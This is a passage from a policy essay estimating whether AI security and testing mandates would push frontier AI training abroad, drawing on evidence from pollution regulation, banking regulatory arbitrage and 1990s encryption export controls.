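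It's also uncertain how well the theory applies to AI. In Baldwin and Krugman's model, the agglomeration rent disappears when trade is completely free, because firms can then serve every customer equally well from anywhere. Companies already sell access to AI models over the internet at almost no shipping cost, so an AI cluster must depend on something other than trade costs, such as the exchange of ideas.

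Evidence for the effect on countries is also thin. *Race to the top or race to the bottom?* (2022) notes that empirical studies have mainly examined local business taxes, although the theory is about countries. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) suggests, in what it calls a "possibly overdrawn conjecture", that clustering works mostly over short distances and so may matter little for tax competition between countries. The short distance is less of a problem for an industry concentrated in one city, since a company can't leave the country without leaving the city.

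A security rule that isolates research teams or keeps foreign researchers out interferes with the exchange of ideas, so it can reduce the location advantage as well as raise the cost of staying. A tax takes some of the money a cluster earns but doesn't stop people from talking to each other.

### What testing costs

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, started his low estimate of the burden of safety rules with the cost of testing. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, had yearly budgets of $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work, since companies pay higher salaries. He estimated that training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, would cost $25–75 billion. On these figures, testing would add about a thousandth or less to the cost of training.

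People at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He guessed that later demands, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are located, might add another 1%. Neither figure comes from a company's accounts, and Alexander considers the possibility that he is wrong by a factor of ten.

Even 2% is far below the 7.5% at which the imaginary company would leave. It is above the 1.3% at which the company would build a new data centre abroad, but a testing duty usually applies wherever the model is trained, so building abroad wouldn't avoid it. Testing rules of this kind should therefore have little effect on where companies train. If Alexander's figure for current rules were ten times too low, though, the rules would add 10% to training costs, and leaving could pay if it freed the company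 from the duty.

### What strong weight security costs

Protecting weights against foreign intelligence agencies would cost much more. The Institute for Progress (IFP) has proposed government-owned data centres at SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, and expects them to need "tens of billions in funding". Only part of that would be the cost of security, because an ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs $35–60 billion.

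The cost of construction delays is easier to estimate. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a three-month delay costs their American data centre about $178 million, or 1.8% of its lifetime value, and that a year's delay costs about as much as a 125% rise in electricity prices. RAND warns that the specialised construction and accreditation needed for the highest level of protection can take years. If a security rule added even one year to construction in the United States but not abroad, the American site would fall to fifth place in the ranking. Companies might then build new data centres abroad even if the security equipment were cheap.

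Security rules would probably hurt AI developers most by slowing their research. RAND finds that its first two levels of protection for technical ideas impose a minimal burden, and that the third resembles what defence contractors already do. The fourth and fifth are "a fundamentally different mode of operation". At the fourth level, staff can't use AI coding assistants that run outside the company's own systems. At the fifth, researchers can't work remotely, may have to live on site, and can't belong to more than one of the most secret teams. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether such strong security was worthwhile, but those who favoured it generally accepted that it would be expensive.

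*Implications of the AI security gap*, a post by a member of Apollo Research, describes how security restrictions would affect researchers' daily work. Researchers would wait for approval before running some experiments, and security staff would forbid others. Researchers would also see fewer results from other teams and have fewer colleagues to consult. They couldn't freely use the newest models to speed up their own work, a restriction that would hold them back more as those models improve.

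Even a modest slowdown could outweigh a rule's other costs. If a rule slows a company's work by 10%, its $50 billion budget buys only $45 billion worth of progress. That loss is 10% of the budget, above the 7.5% at which leaving breaks even. Losing about four weeks' progress a year would be enough to reach that threshold. This rough calculation overstates the cost if much of the budget goes to serving existing customers, whom the rule may hardly affect, and understates it if falling a month behind a foreign rival loses the company a large share of its market.

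In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the policy researcher Miles Brundage also thinks that delay costs more than direct spending. He calls a security measure "untenable" for a company if it slows research by 50%, or annoys researchers so much that they join a competitor or leave the country. In the example above, a 50% slowdown would cost $25 billion a year, enough to justify trying to leave even with an 80% chance that the government would block the attempt. But the 50% is hypothetical, and Brundage thinks most individual measures have much smaller effects.

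Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy, is more pessimistic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that the company could not plausibly secure its model weights against state-backed attackers within about two years unless it paused development, "potentially for years", or did something with a similar effect. This is his personal view, and he was defending a decision to loosen the company's commitments. If he is right, a law requiring that level of security immediately would cost far more than any break-even figure in the example.

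The cost of complying with a rule depends heavily on how much notice companies get. Thiergart and colleagues aim to enable developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and then to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Their plan relies on companies starting early on buildings and specialised chips, which they can't add at short notice. A rule announced several years ahead could therefore be much cheaper to meet than the same rule imposed suddenly.

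How much a rule affects a company also depends on who else has to comply. Brundage's slowdown is untenable partly because a company's competitors would continue at full speed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic made a similar argument for revising its policy, saying it would fall behind if it alone slowed down to add safeguards. A law that slowed every American developer equally would remove most of that disadvantage, because each would fall behind only its foreign competitors. Estimates of what strong security would cost a company acting alone therefore overstate the cost of a rule that also binds its main rivals.

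### How a government could lower the cost of staying

A government that wants strict security without losing development can pay part of *C*. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends co-funding and shared infrastructure, and argues that private firms can't reach SL5 without government help, including counterintelligence support. If firms do need that help, a company that wants SL5 for its own sake also has a reason to stay in a country whose government can provide it.

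The other option is to raise *R*. *Compute in America*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, proposes "special compute zones", where the government would offer faster and more predictable energy permits and require adequate security in return. Opening a data centre three months sooner should be worth nearly 2% of its lifetime value, by Phillips-Robins and colleagues' figures. That could cover the cost of a modest security rule, but it wouldn't compensate a company for losing a tenth of its research speed.

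## What pollution rules did to the location of industry

Security mandates on AI are too new for anyone to know how many companies they drive away, but pollution rules have a much longer record. Since the 1970s, rich countries have made factories pay to clean up their smoke and waste, while many poorer countries have demanded less. Economists have tried to measure how much industry moved as a result.

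The pollution haven effect is easily confused with the pollution haven hypothesis. The effect is that stricter rules shift some activity abroad at the margin, if nothing else changes. The hypothesis is the much stronger claim that differences in rules outweigh wages, raw materials and everything else that decides where factories go, so that dirty industry ends up wherever the rules are weakest. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, called the hypothesis one of the most hotly debated predictions in international economics.

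The effect can exist even if the hypothesis is false. A country might lose 3 of its 100 steelworks after adopting a stricter rule, while the other 97 stay because their ore and customers are nearby. People who warn that AI companies will flee are making a claim similar to the hypothesis. In the break-even example, the company that stays but builds its next data centre abroad is evidence only of the effect.

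### Why early studies found so little

Economic research on how pollution rules affect where factories locate began to appear only in the 1980s, according to *Location Decisions of U.S. Polluting Plants* (2014), a review published by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Until then, there were few data on individual factories, and before the clean air and water laws of the 1970s, compliance cost too little to matter.

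Most of the early studies compared industries or places at a single moment, which is misleading because strict places differ from lax ones in other ways. *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008) illustrates this with American trade between 1977 and 1986. Pollution control cost the 20 most affected industries 4.8% of their value added, and the 20 least affected 0.12%. The United States tended to import cleaner goods from Mexico and dirtier ones from Canada, the opposite of what would be expected if these costs decided trade, since Mexico's rules were presumably laxer. This was probably because Canada has the natural resources that dirty industries use, while Mexico had cheap labour.

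It would be easy to make the same mistake about AI, by blaming Europe's shortage of frontier developers on its digital rules alone.

The costs of regulation are also hard to measure, because the factories with the highest costs can close and drop out of the data. Suppose half of an industry spends 1% of its value added on abatement and the other half spends 9%, for an average of 5%. A new rule raises these figures to 2% and 12%. The dirty half closes, and imports replace its goods. A researcher who looks at the surviving factories sees average costs of 2% and concludes that imports rose while the burden of regulation fell.

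Some researchers found that industries with high abatement costs were leading exporters, and suggested this was because regulation prompts companies to find cheaper ways of working. Abiri similarly argues that good rules help the companies they bind. Levinson and Taylor thought statistical problems better explained the export finding.

To get round the first problem, they followed about 130 industries over ten years and estimated an equation of this form:

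net imports = *a* × abatement costs + *b* × tariffs + industry effect + year effect + error

Net imports are imports minus exports, as a share of what the industry ships. The industry effect controls for anything about an industry that stays the same, such as its dependence on timber, and the year effect controls for anything that affects all industries at once. So *a* shows whether net imports grew fastest in the industries where abatement costs grew fastest, and they did for both countries.

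To address the second problem, Levinson and Taylor predicted each industry's abatement costs from the pollution that other industries produced in the states where it had its factories, and from the incomes of people in those states. Both affect how strict a state's rules are, but neither should depend on one industry's imports. With these predicted costs, the estimated effect more than doubled for Mexico and rose by half for Canada.

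The larger estimates imply that rising abatement costs added $14 million a year to the average industry's net imports from Mexico and $79 million to its net imports from Canada, in 1982 dollars, or about a tenth of the growth in trade over the period. For the 20 industries whose costs rose most, the figures were $82 million and $453 million, or more than half of the growth in trade. The figures for these 20 industries are less certain because they apply an average relationship to extreme cases. The predictions of abatement costs also failed a standard validity test. The simpler method gives effects two-fifths to two-thirds as large, still well above zero.

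*Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four trade studies on the United States, including Levinson and Taylor's, all of which found that stricter policy raised net imports. It also points out that they don't show where foreign production or pollution increased. An extra tonne of imported steel might come from an American company's new foreign mill or from an existing foreign rival. These studies therefore can't distinguish relocation from displacement.

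### Which industries moved

Averages also hid the effect because they mixed industries that could move with ones that couldn't. Ederington, Levinson and Minier, in *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), studied 382 American industries from 1978 to 1992. Across all industries and trading partners, a 20% rise in an industry's environmental costs was associated with a rise of less than 1% in its net imports, too small to distinguish from chance.

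Split by destination, the trade data show no significant effect on trade with other rich countries, but a statistically significant effect on trade with poorer countries, about five times as large as the overall average. A company gains little by moving to a country that has similar rules, or will have them by the time its new factory opens.

They then tested three things that might hold an industry in place:

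- Transport costs, which are high for goods such as cement that factories have to make near their customers.
- Plant costs, measured by the value of an industry's buildings and other structures relative to its yearly shipments.
- Clustering, measured by how geographically concentrated the industry is within the United States.

A rise of one percentage point in environmental costs (as a share of spending on materials) increased net imports by 0.96 points for an industry in the middle on all three. The increase was 1.5 points for a highly mobile industry and only 0.2 points for a highly immobile one.

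Of the three factors, plant costs mattered most, and only they remained statistically significant when Ederington and colleagues tested all three together. Clustering had no clear effect. This is weak evidence against Baldwin and Krugman's theory that clusters can bear extra costs, because an industry may be concentrated in one region for a local resource and still be able to move abroad.

The researchers also expected the most heavily regulated industries to be the most sensitive to further cost increases. Those industries were, if anything, less sensitive, apparently because polluting industries also tend to have expensive plants that are hard to move. Once the researchers accounted for mobility, the difference nearly disappeared. A large cost increase still moves more activity than a small one, but an industry's current compliance spending doesn't help predict how it will react to the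 next rule.

### How companies shifted production

The trade studies can't show what individual companies did. *U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna, 2006) followed 2,235 American multinationals between 1966 and 1999. Each year, under the Clean Air Act, the government listed the counties that failed national air standards. A factory that emitted the relevant pollutant in one of those counties faced strict regulation, while a similar factory in a cleaner county faced little. Hanna could therefore compare companies in the same industry, and the same company before and after its counties failed the standards.

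Hanna estimated that the average level of regulation raised companies' foreign assets in polluting industries by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. The version of the study published in 2010 has the same main results. The total increase in foreign assets equaled only about 0.6% of these companies' domestic assets in polluting industries.

Regulated companies were no more likely than others to start investing abroad, and they didn't enter more countries. Larger companies accounted for most of the effect, and they seem to have expanded production at foreign plants they already had. They also didn't favour developing countries, as the trade results might suggest. About four-fifths of their foreign assets were already in rich countries, so they could expand most easily there. An AI developer that already has data centres in several countries could do the same by putting more of its next chips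 in Norway than in Texas, and it wouldn't have to announce that it was leaving.

A national security mandate would probably have a larger effect than Hanna's averages, for two reasons. First, it would cover every American site, while the average company in the study had only 6% of its plants in a given industry under strict rules. Hanna's estimates imply that a company going from no regulated plants to all regulated plants would add about $33 million to its foreign assets in that industry, compared with an average holding of $37 million. Second, a company that moved to escape a national rule would have to go abroad, while companies could avoid the Clean Air Act's strict rules by moving to a cleaner American county. Hanna cites research showing that they tended to choose such counties for new plants.

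By contrast, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market shifted emissions out of Europe. Since 2005 the scheme has required power stations and heavy industry in the EU to have a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The paper examined 1,122 multinationals, 261 of them subject to the scheme, using emissions they reported by region for 2007 to 2014. It found no evidence of a shift even within energy-intensive companies or towards countries with lax climate policies. Multinationals should be the first to move, since they already operate in several places.

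Dechezleprêtre and colleagues concluded that modest differences in carbon prices don't cause leakage, but this may not extend to large differences. The EU gave companies many of their permits free, partly to stop them from leaving, and World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* notes that the carbon price has risen since the research that found little leakage. For AI, the result suggests that rules that cost little to follow, such as a duty to test models, are unlikely to drive development abroad. It provides little evidence about the effect of requiring developers to defend model weights against foreign intelligence agencies.

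### An industry that did move

The clearest case of an industry moving to escape a pollution rule is the recycling of old car batteries. Recyclers melt them down for their lead, which is poisonous, especially to young children. In January 2009 the United States cut its limit on lead in outdoor air by nine-tenths, while Mexico kept its own limit at the old American level. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) traces the shift of battery recycling to Mexico that followed.

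American exports of used batteries to Mexico were roughly flat at first after 2005, then quadrupled by the end of 2014. Value added at Mexican recycling plants grew by 243% between 2008 and 2013, up from 62% in the previous five years, while similar Mexican industries shrank slightly. Of the 15 recycling plants operating in the United States in 2007, 10 were still open at the end of 2014.

The harm also moved from the United States to Mexico. Lead in the air near the affected American plants fell by 44%. In Mexico, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by about 2 percentage points, from 9.5%, among mothers living within two miles of a recycling plant, relative to those living slightly farther away.

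The cost of complying doesn't look large enough to explain all this. Tanaka and colleagues cite an estimate that 14 American plants would together have had to spend $9.6 million a year to meet the new limit. American recyclers produced about a million tonnes of lead a year, so that comes to roughly $10 a tonne. The cost was probably much higher for some of the older plants, and a plant in an area that broke the new limit could expect further regulation. Still, the case suggests that a fairly cheap rule can move an industry if moving is easy enough. Used batteries and lead are easy to transport, and Mexico already had recycling plants that could take more work.

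Tanaka and colleagues accept that battery recycling may be unusual for these reasons. Even so, most of the industry stayed. American output of recycled lead fell by only 13% between 2007 and 2014, and one company opened a new plant in South Carolina.

### How mobile is frontier training?

Training a frontier model resembles battery recycling in some ways and cement in others.

| | Pollution research | Frontier training |
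|---|---|---|
| Cost of the rule | Averaged 1.2% of value added, and up to 11.8% in the worst-affected industry | Perhaps 1–2% of training costs for testing; possibly 10% of the whole budget for strict weight security |
| Transport cost | Industries with cheap transport moved more | Close to zero, because model weights travel as files |
| Plant cost | The strongest brake on movement | Very high |
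| Nearby customers | Kept makers of heavy goods in place | Unnecessary for training |
| Clustering | No clear effect | Strong, but nobody has measured how far it offsets a rule |
| Rules at the destination | Trade shifted towards countries with laxer rules | Depends on whether allied countries adopt similar mandates |

Ederington and colleagues' results make it possible to say roughly how high a plant cost has to be before it holds an industry in place. When they tested plant costs alone, they estimated that a one-point rise in environmental costs increased net imports by:

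2.12 − 5.47 × *K* percentage points

where *K* is the value of an industry's structures divided by its yearly shipments. At the average *K* of 0.237, the increase is about 0.8 points. It reaches zero when *K* is about 0.39. A one-gigawatt AI data centre has $7–12 billion of land and construction, so its *K* would be above 0.39 unless it produced at least $18–31 billion worth of computing a year. That is about half of what the whole site costs to build, chips included. Most data centres probably produce less, which would put them among the industries that hardly responded to pollution rules. This is only a rough placement, since the equation describes American factories in the 1980s.

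Money already invested in a plant discourages a company from moving it, but doesn't stop the company from building new ones elsewhere. This matters more in AI than it did in steel or paper because AI is growing faster. If an industry grew by 5% a year and built every new plant abroad, half of its capacity would be abroad after about 14 years. If its capacity doubled in two years, this would take two years. A fast-growing industry can therefore shift abroad through displacement alone, with new capacity built there and no existing plant moved. A study that looked only for closures and departures would miss this shift.

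Levinson and Taylor note that many environmental rules exempted plants that were already operating. A security mandate with a similar exemption would give companies a reason to keep their old American data centres and build new ones elsewhere.

### Where the comparison fails

Governments rarely forbade polluting companies to leave, which is the most important difference from the case of AI. An American paper company that wanted to build a mill in Canada didn't need the president's permission, and national security didn't depend on keeping the mill in the United States. Pollution research therefore shows how much industry moves when governments don't stop it. Because the government might block an AI developer from leaving, the pollution figures probably overstate how much frontier training would move abroad.

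Law did restrict where the batteries could go. Most countries have joined the Basel Convention, a treaty on hazardous waste that in principle stops its members from trading such waste with non-members unless they have a separate agreement. The United States never ratified it, and has agreements to export hazardous waste only with Canada and Mexico. American recyclers therefore couldn't choose whichever country had the laxest rules. Mexico was the only poorer country open to them. Controls on advanced chips could similarly leave AI developers with few places to go.

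Pollution research also covers hundreds of industries and thousands of companies, so an average is informative. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and an average can't show whether any of them will leave. If a rule makes each of ten companies 5% likely to leave, the expected loss is half a company, but the actual loss is either nothing or at least a tenth of the industry.

Studies of pollution rules are also of little help in predicting whether people will move, because those rules didn't restrict whom a factory could employ. A rule that keeps foreign researchers away from advanced models could drive them out of the country even if no data centre moves, and none of the research on steel, paper or lead measures how many would leave.

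Lead does most of its damage close to where it escapes. When battery recycling moved to Mexico, people living near American plants breathed cleaner air, and Mexican families were harmed instead. A country that drives AI training abroad gets no such benefit, because a model stolen from a foreign data centre is as dangerous to it as one stolen at home.

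## What financial regulation did to the location of banking

A bank can sometimes avoid a country's rule by recording a loan at an office in another country. The loan then falls under the other country's law, while the banker and the borrower stay where they are. A steelworks, by contrast, would have to close and reopen abroad. Banking therefore has the longest record of regulatory arbitrage with very little relocation.

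### Dollars in London

In the 1950s, banks in London began taking deposits in dollars. Dollar deposits outside the United States became known as Eurodollars. American rules helped this market grow. Regulation Q capped the interest that banks in the United States could pay on deposits, and those banks also had to hold part of each deposit in reserve, where it earned nothing. Neither rule covered dollars deposited in London.

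Suppose a bank can lend at 8% and has to keep a tenth of its New York deposits in reserve. If it takes a $100 million deposit in New York, it can lend $90 million and earn $7.2 million a year. If it records the deposit in London, it can lend all of it and earn $8 million. The bank gains nearly the full $800,000 difference if the only cost is an entry in a different ledger. In the break-even model, the lost location advantage and the moving cost are both close to zero, so even a rule that costs banks little can move a lot of business.

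In the 1960s the American government also tried to stop dollars from leaving the country. Starting in 1963 it taxed purchases of foreign securities, and from 1965 it asked banks to limit lending to foreigners. American banks responded by serving foreign customers from their London branches, using dollars deposited there. When market interest rates rose far above the Regulation Q cap in 1969, banks lost large deposits at home and borrowed from their foreign branches instead. This borrowing roughly doubled during the year, to about $15 billion, before the Federal Reserve imposed a reserve requirement on it.

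Banks that couldn't justify a London office opened branches in the Bahamas or the Cayman Islands. Many of these branches had little more than a nameplate, and staff in New York did the work. In December 1981 the Federal Reserve let banks keep separate books at home for foreign customers' deposits, which were exempt from reserve requirements, and they quickly brought back large sums from the Caribbean.

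But London kept its market after the United States dropped its capital controls in 1974 and phased out most interest caps by 1986. By then the city had the traders, lawyers and customers that the Caribbean branches lacked. This fits Baldwin and Krugman's warning that repealing a rule may not bring back an industry that has clustered elsewhere.

### Swaps without a guarantee

A swap is a contract to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. The Dodd-Frank Act required dealers to report their swaps, put many of them through clearing houses and trade some on regulated platforms. In 2013 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates most swaps, said that many of these rules would cover a bank's foreign affiliate if the American parent guaranteed its debts.

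Several large American banks then removed the guarantees from some of their affiliates' contracts, which took those swaps outside many of the rules without requiring the traders to move. Reuters reported in 2015 that some American swaps markets had lost 95% of their trading volume in under two years.

The risk to the United States probably fell much less than that. A large bank might well rescue a failing affiliate to protect its own reputation, even if it hadn't promised to. In 2016 the commission closed part of the gap with a rule on collateral, which covered foreign affiliates included in an American parent's accounts, even those the parent hadn't guaranteed.

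### How much lending moved

Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, looked for this behaviour across the world. They took banks from 26 countries and measured the yearly growth of their loans and investments in 120 countries between 1996 and 2007. They then compared it with surveys of how strictly each country regulated banks. In simplified form, their main equation was:

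growth in foreign claims = *a* × strictness at home + *b* × strictness abroad + legal institutions + other controls + error

They found that *a* was positive and *b* negative, so money tended to flow from strict countries to lax ones. Growth was 1.05 percentage points higher when capital rules at home were stricter by one standard deviation (a typical difference between countries), and 0.77 points lower when the receiving country's rules were stricter by the same amount. These effects are large compared with average growth of 2.9% a year.

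But banks seem to have wanted courts that would make borrowers repay, as well as light regulation. In a related test, the country with the fewest restrictions on banks' activities attracted 2.6% more growth in bank money than the country with the most. A one-standard-deviation improvement in creditors' legal rights was associated with about 6% more growth. Differences in regulation also had a much stronger effect when the receiving country was rich or protected property well.

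It's hard to be sure that the rules caused these flows, since governments may change their rules in response to the flows. Houston and colleagues tried to address this by predicting each country's regulation from things like its latitude and ethnic diversity. The main results held, but latitude could plausibly affect bank lending other than through regulation.

The data also classify loans by the bank's nationality, so a loan from an American bank's London branch to a British company counts as American. The study therefore shows banks expanding abroad rather than leaving their home countries. Among 301 large banks, those from countries with strict regulation were more likely to own subsidiaries in countries with lax regulation. A subsidiary is a separate local company under the host country's rules, while loans made directly from head office often remain under the home country's rules.

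Banks also bought foreign rivals. Karolyi and Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, examined 916 cross-border takeovers and found that the buyer's country tended to regulate banks more strictly than the target's. The buyers may have been escaping strict rules, but such takeovers could also put badly supervised banks under better management. Karolyi has written that regulatory arbitrage need not always be a concern.

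### When unregulated rivals fill the gap

The best estimate of leakage in banking comes from Britain. Between 1998 and 2007, its Financial Services Authority set a separate minimum for each bank's capital (shareholders' money and similar funds that absorb losses). The minimums ranged from 8% to 23% of a bank's assets, weighted by risk. They applied to British banks and the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' British branches, which are legally part of the parent bank. Regulators in the parent's home country set the requirement for those branches, typically 8%.

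Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, used this difference to compare 104 regulated banks with 173 branches. The regulator based its decisions mostly on how a bank was organised and gave little weight to recent changes in its lending, so it was easier to separate the effect of the rule from the effect of bad loans.

When a bank's minimum rose by one percentage point, its lending growth fell by a total of 5.7 to 8 points. Branches lending to the same industries then stepped in. For each 1% that the rule took off regulated banks' lending, the branches increased theirs by about 3%. The average branch was much smaller, lending £630 million a quarter against £9.5 billion for the average regulated bank, but there were more of them:

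leakage = 3.0 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) ≈ 0.33

So other lenders offset about a third of the intended reduction in lending. This figure measures lending, whereas the AI example measures harm, but the idea is the same. The true figure is probably higher, because Aiyar and colleagues didn't count loans from abroad or money companies raised by selling bonds.

Other regulated banks didn't fill the gap, even when their requirements hadn't changed. Banking groups with both a subsidiary and a branch in Britain seem to have moved loans from the subsidiary to the branch. In preliminary results, this shift within groups was larger than the shift between unrelated banks.

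### Small companies and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Companies can also choose where to list their shares without moving their operations. In 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules for companies listed in the United States, including foreign ones. Executives had to certify company accounts, and companies had to assess their internal financial controls. Critics soon blamed the law for driving foreign listings from New York to London.

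In *Regulation and Bonding*, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) studied all listings on American and British exchanges from 1995 to 2006. They modelled whether companies chose between exchanges differently after 2002, accounting for differences between companies, industries and countries. Large foreign companies were about as likely as before to prefer an American exchange to London's main market, but small ones became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's lightly regulated Alternative Investment Market.

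Part of the reason is that some compliance costs are nearly fixed. If following the law costs $2 million a year, that is 0.02% of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion, but 4% for one with $50 million. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley) compared American companies with foreign ones and found that the act seemed to push small American firms out of public markets in its first year but had little effect on large ones.

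Some companies also want strict rules, because listing under them reassures investors. Piotroski and Srinivasan call this "bonding." An AI developer might similarly value a demanding security standard if it would reassure customers who worry about theft.

### The jobs that Brexit was supposed to move

When Britain left the EU's single market, its banks lost the automatic right to sell services across the EU. This gave them a strong legal reason to move some business, although they weren't fleeing a strict rule. Many people had predicted how much they would move. In 2016 the consultancy Oliver Wyman estimated that Britain would lose up to 35,000 jobs in finance, or 75,000 including related work, if the break was severe. It was severe, because the December 2020 trade deal did very little for financial services.

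The accounting firm EY found that by early 2022 large financial companies had announced moves of about 7,000 jobs, a fifth of the number forecast for finance. The same companies had announced transfers of about £1.3 trillion in assets, which moved much more readily than staff.

In 2024, however, the Lord Mayor of London, Michael Mainelli, roughly estimated that the City had lost nearly 40,000 jobs to Brexit, although total employment there had grown since the referendum. His figure could include jobs that banks created in Dublin or Paris instead of London, which EY's count of relocations would partly miss. If Mainelli is right, the forecast looks five times too high for jobs that moved, but fairly accurate once jobs created elsewhere instead of in London are included.

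### Banks that threatened to leave

Banks sometimes change their legal domicile. Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, moved its head office from Stockholm to Helsinki in 2018, after Sweden planned to raise the fees banks pay towards the cost of future failures. Nordea expected to save at least €1 billion over time, and few of its staff had to move. HSBC spent ten months considering whether to leave London and decided in February 2016 to stay. By then the UK government had promised to cut its tax on banks, so it is unclear whether HSBC would have stayed without the cut.

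UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, is in a similar dispute. In 2023 it took over its failing rival Credit Suisse in a rescue arranged by the state. The government then proposed that UBS back its holdings in foreign subsidiaries entirely with core capital, so that losses abroad would be less likely to bring down the Swiss parent. UBS currently has to cover about 45% of these holdings with core capital and can use a weaker form of capital for another 17%, according to Bilanz's *Nationalratskommission bestätigt dickeren UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026).

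In September 2026, the upper house of the Swiss parliament chose a 90% capital requirement for foreign subsidiaries (Siegert, *What the too-big-to-fail Swiss parliament vote means for UBS*, 2026). UBS estimated that this would add about $16 billion to its capital requirement (EconoTimes, *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries*, 2026). That week, *UBS considers an exit from Switzerland* (Hoffman, 2026) reported that the bank's leaders had revived discussions about combining with a foreign bank. The chief executive, Sergio Ermotti, has also threatened to move UBS out of Switzerland (Swissinfo, *UBS boss Ermotti makes clearest Swiss exit threat*).

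Parliament hasn't backed down in response to the threats. On 24 November a committee of the lower house also voted for 90%, by 13 votes to 12; the minority preferred 80%. The full house takes up the bill in December. If it agrees, the law is settled unless opponents force a referendum; otherwise, Bilanz expects the two houses to resolve their differences in spring 2027.

UBS would keep the $16 billion in extra capital and could invest it, so the yearly cost would be only the higher return that shareholders expect compared with lenders. If that difference is 5 percentage points, the cost would be about $800 million a year. That is a lot, but moving would cost money too, and UBS has other options. *‘Switzerland has spoken’. Will UBS leave?* (Foy, 2026) describes some of them, including holding more capital and shrinking the international business. Because the rule applies to foreign subsidiaries,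 it could lead UBS to concentrate more of its business in Switzerland.

### The Basel agreements and what they left open

Governments have spent half a century trying to close these gaps. In 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt left foreign banks unpaid, the central banks of ten rich countries set up a committee in Basel. Its early agreements divided up the supervision of international banks, and from 1983 they made home regulators responsible for examining each bank's worldwide business as a whole. In 1988 the committee agreed on a minimum capital ratio of 8%.

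The agreements aren't treaties, and each country writes its own rules to carry them out. Host countries do some of the enforcing. The bank BCCI had split itself between Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, so no regulator saw all of it, and it collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud. The committee then said that countries could turn away foreign banks that lacked proper supervision at home. This resembles the "club" that Heim and colleagues propose for AI chips, with access to customers as the reward for following the rules.

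A common minimum does little for a country that wants stricter rules. In the British study, regulated banks had to hold nearly 11% capital on average, while the branches' home countries typically required 8%. All of these banks could be complying with Basel, and the foreign branches would still offset a third of the effect of Britain's higher requirements.

Basel III, agreed in 2010, partly fixed this through reciprocity. It includes an extra capital requirement of up to 2.5%, which a country can impose when lending grows too fast. Other countries then apply it to their own banks' lending there. But reciprocity covers only that requirement, so it wouldn't have covered the separate minimums in the British study, and it doesn't apply to lenders that aren't banks.

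Host countries have also acted alone. In 2014 the Federal Reserve ordered large foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a single American holding company, which has to meet American capital rules. After Brexit, the European Central Bank worried that banks were signing contracts in Frankfurt or Paris and passing the risk straight back to London. It reviewed 264 trading desks and found that about 70% used such arrangements. For the most important desks, it told banks to put more traders and risk managers in the EU.

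### Which AI rules a company could escape on paper

An AI developer could copy some of what the banks did. It could assign a model to a foreign subsidiary to escape a security mandate, much as the banks removed the guarantees from swaps. A mandate would be harder to escape if it covered the whole corporate group, as consolidated supervision does, or anyone who keeps model weights in the United States.

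Foreign rivals could also replace some of the lost supply, as the branches did in Britain, but the one-third figure doesn't carry over to AI. Loans are much alike, while a customer who needs the best model may have no close substitute, so foreign rivals could replace less. But they could also replace more, because a foreign AI developer can sell over the internet from anywhere, while the foreign branches needed offices in Britain.

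Houston and colleagues' results suggest that an AI developer looking for lighter rules would probably choose somewhere like Canada or Norway over a country with no rules and unreliable courts, because a data centre full of expensive chips depends on property rights even more than a loan does.

An AI training run is much harder to move abroad on paper than a swap. A bank can record a New York trader's swap in London because the swap is only a contract, but a training run happens in a particular building. American inspectors can therefore reach it unless the developer can find a data centre abroad with enough free capacity.

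## What earlier US security controls did to encryption, satellites and pathogen research

The United States has previously imposed burdensome national security rules on civilian industry and research. It limited exports of encryption software in the 1990s, classed commercial satellites as munitions in 1999, and restricted work on dangerous pathogens after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The encryption and satellite rules resemble limits on foreign access to AI models, because companies could make what they liked at home but needed permission to sell it abroad. The pathogen rules are closer to requirements to secure model weights and screen staff, because they changed how people worked inside American laboratories.

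### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. In the early 1990s the American government classed most encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a State Department licence to export it. From 1992 they could export mass-market software under much lighter rules if its keys were only 40 bits long, which allows about a trillion keys. There are 65,536 times as many possible 56-bit keys, and in 1998 a machine that cost about $250,000 to build searched through them and found the right one.

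According to the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), the government wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. It also wanted to use companies' licence applications to learn what they were developing.

The export rules weakened encryption inside the United States even though they did not limit its sale there. American vendors made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product cost more than supporting one, so many put weak encryption in every copy. Netscape sold Americans a browser with strong encryption, but far more of them used the weak version because they could download it.

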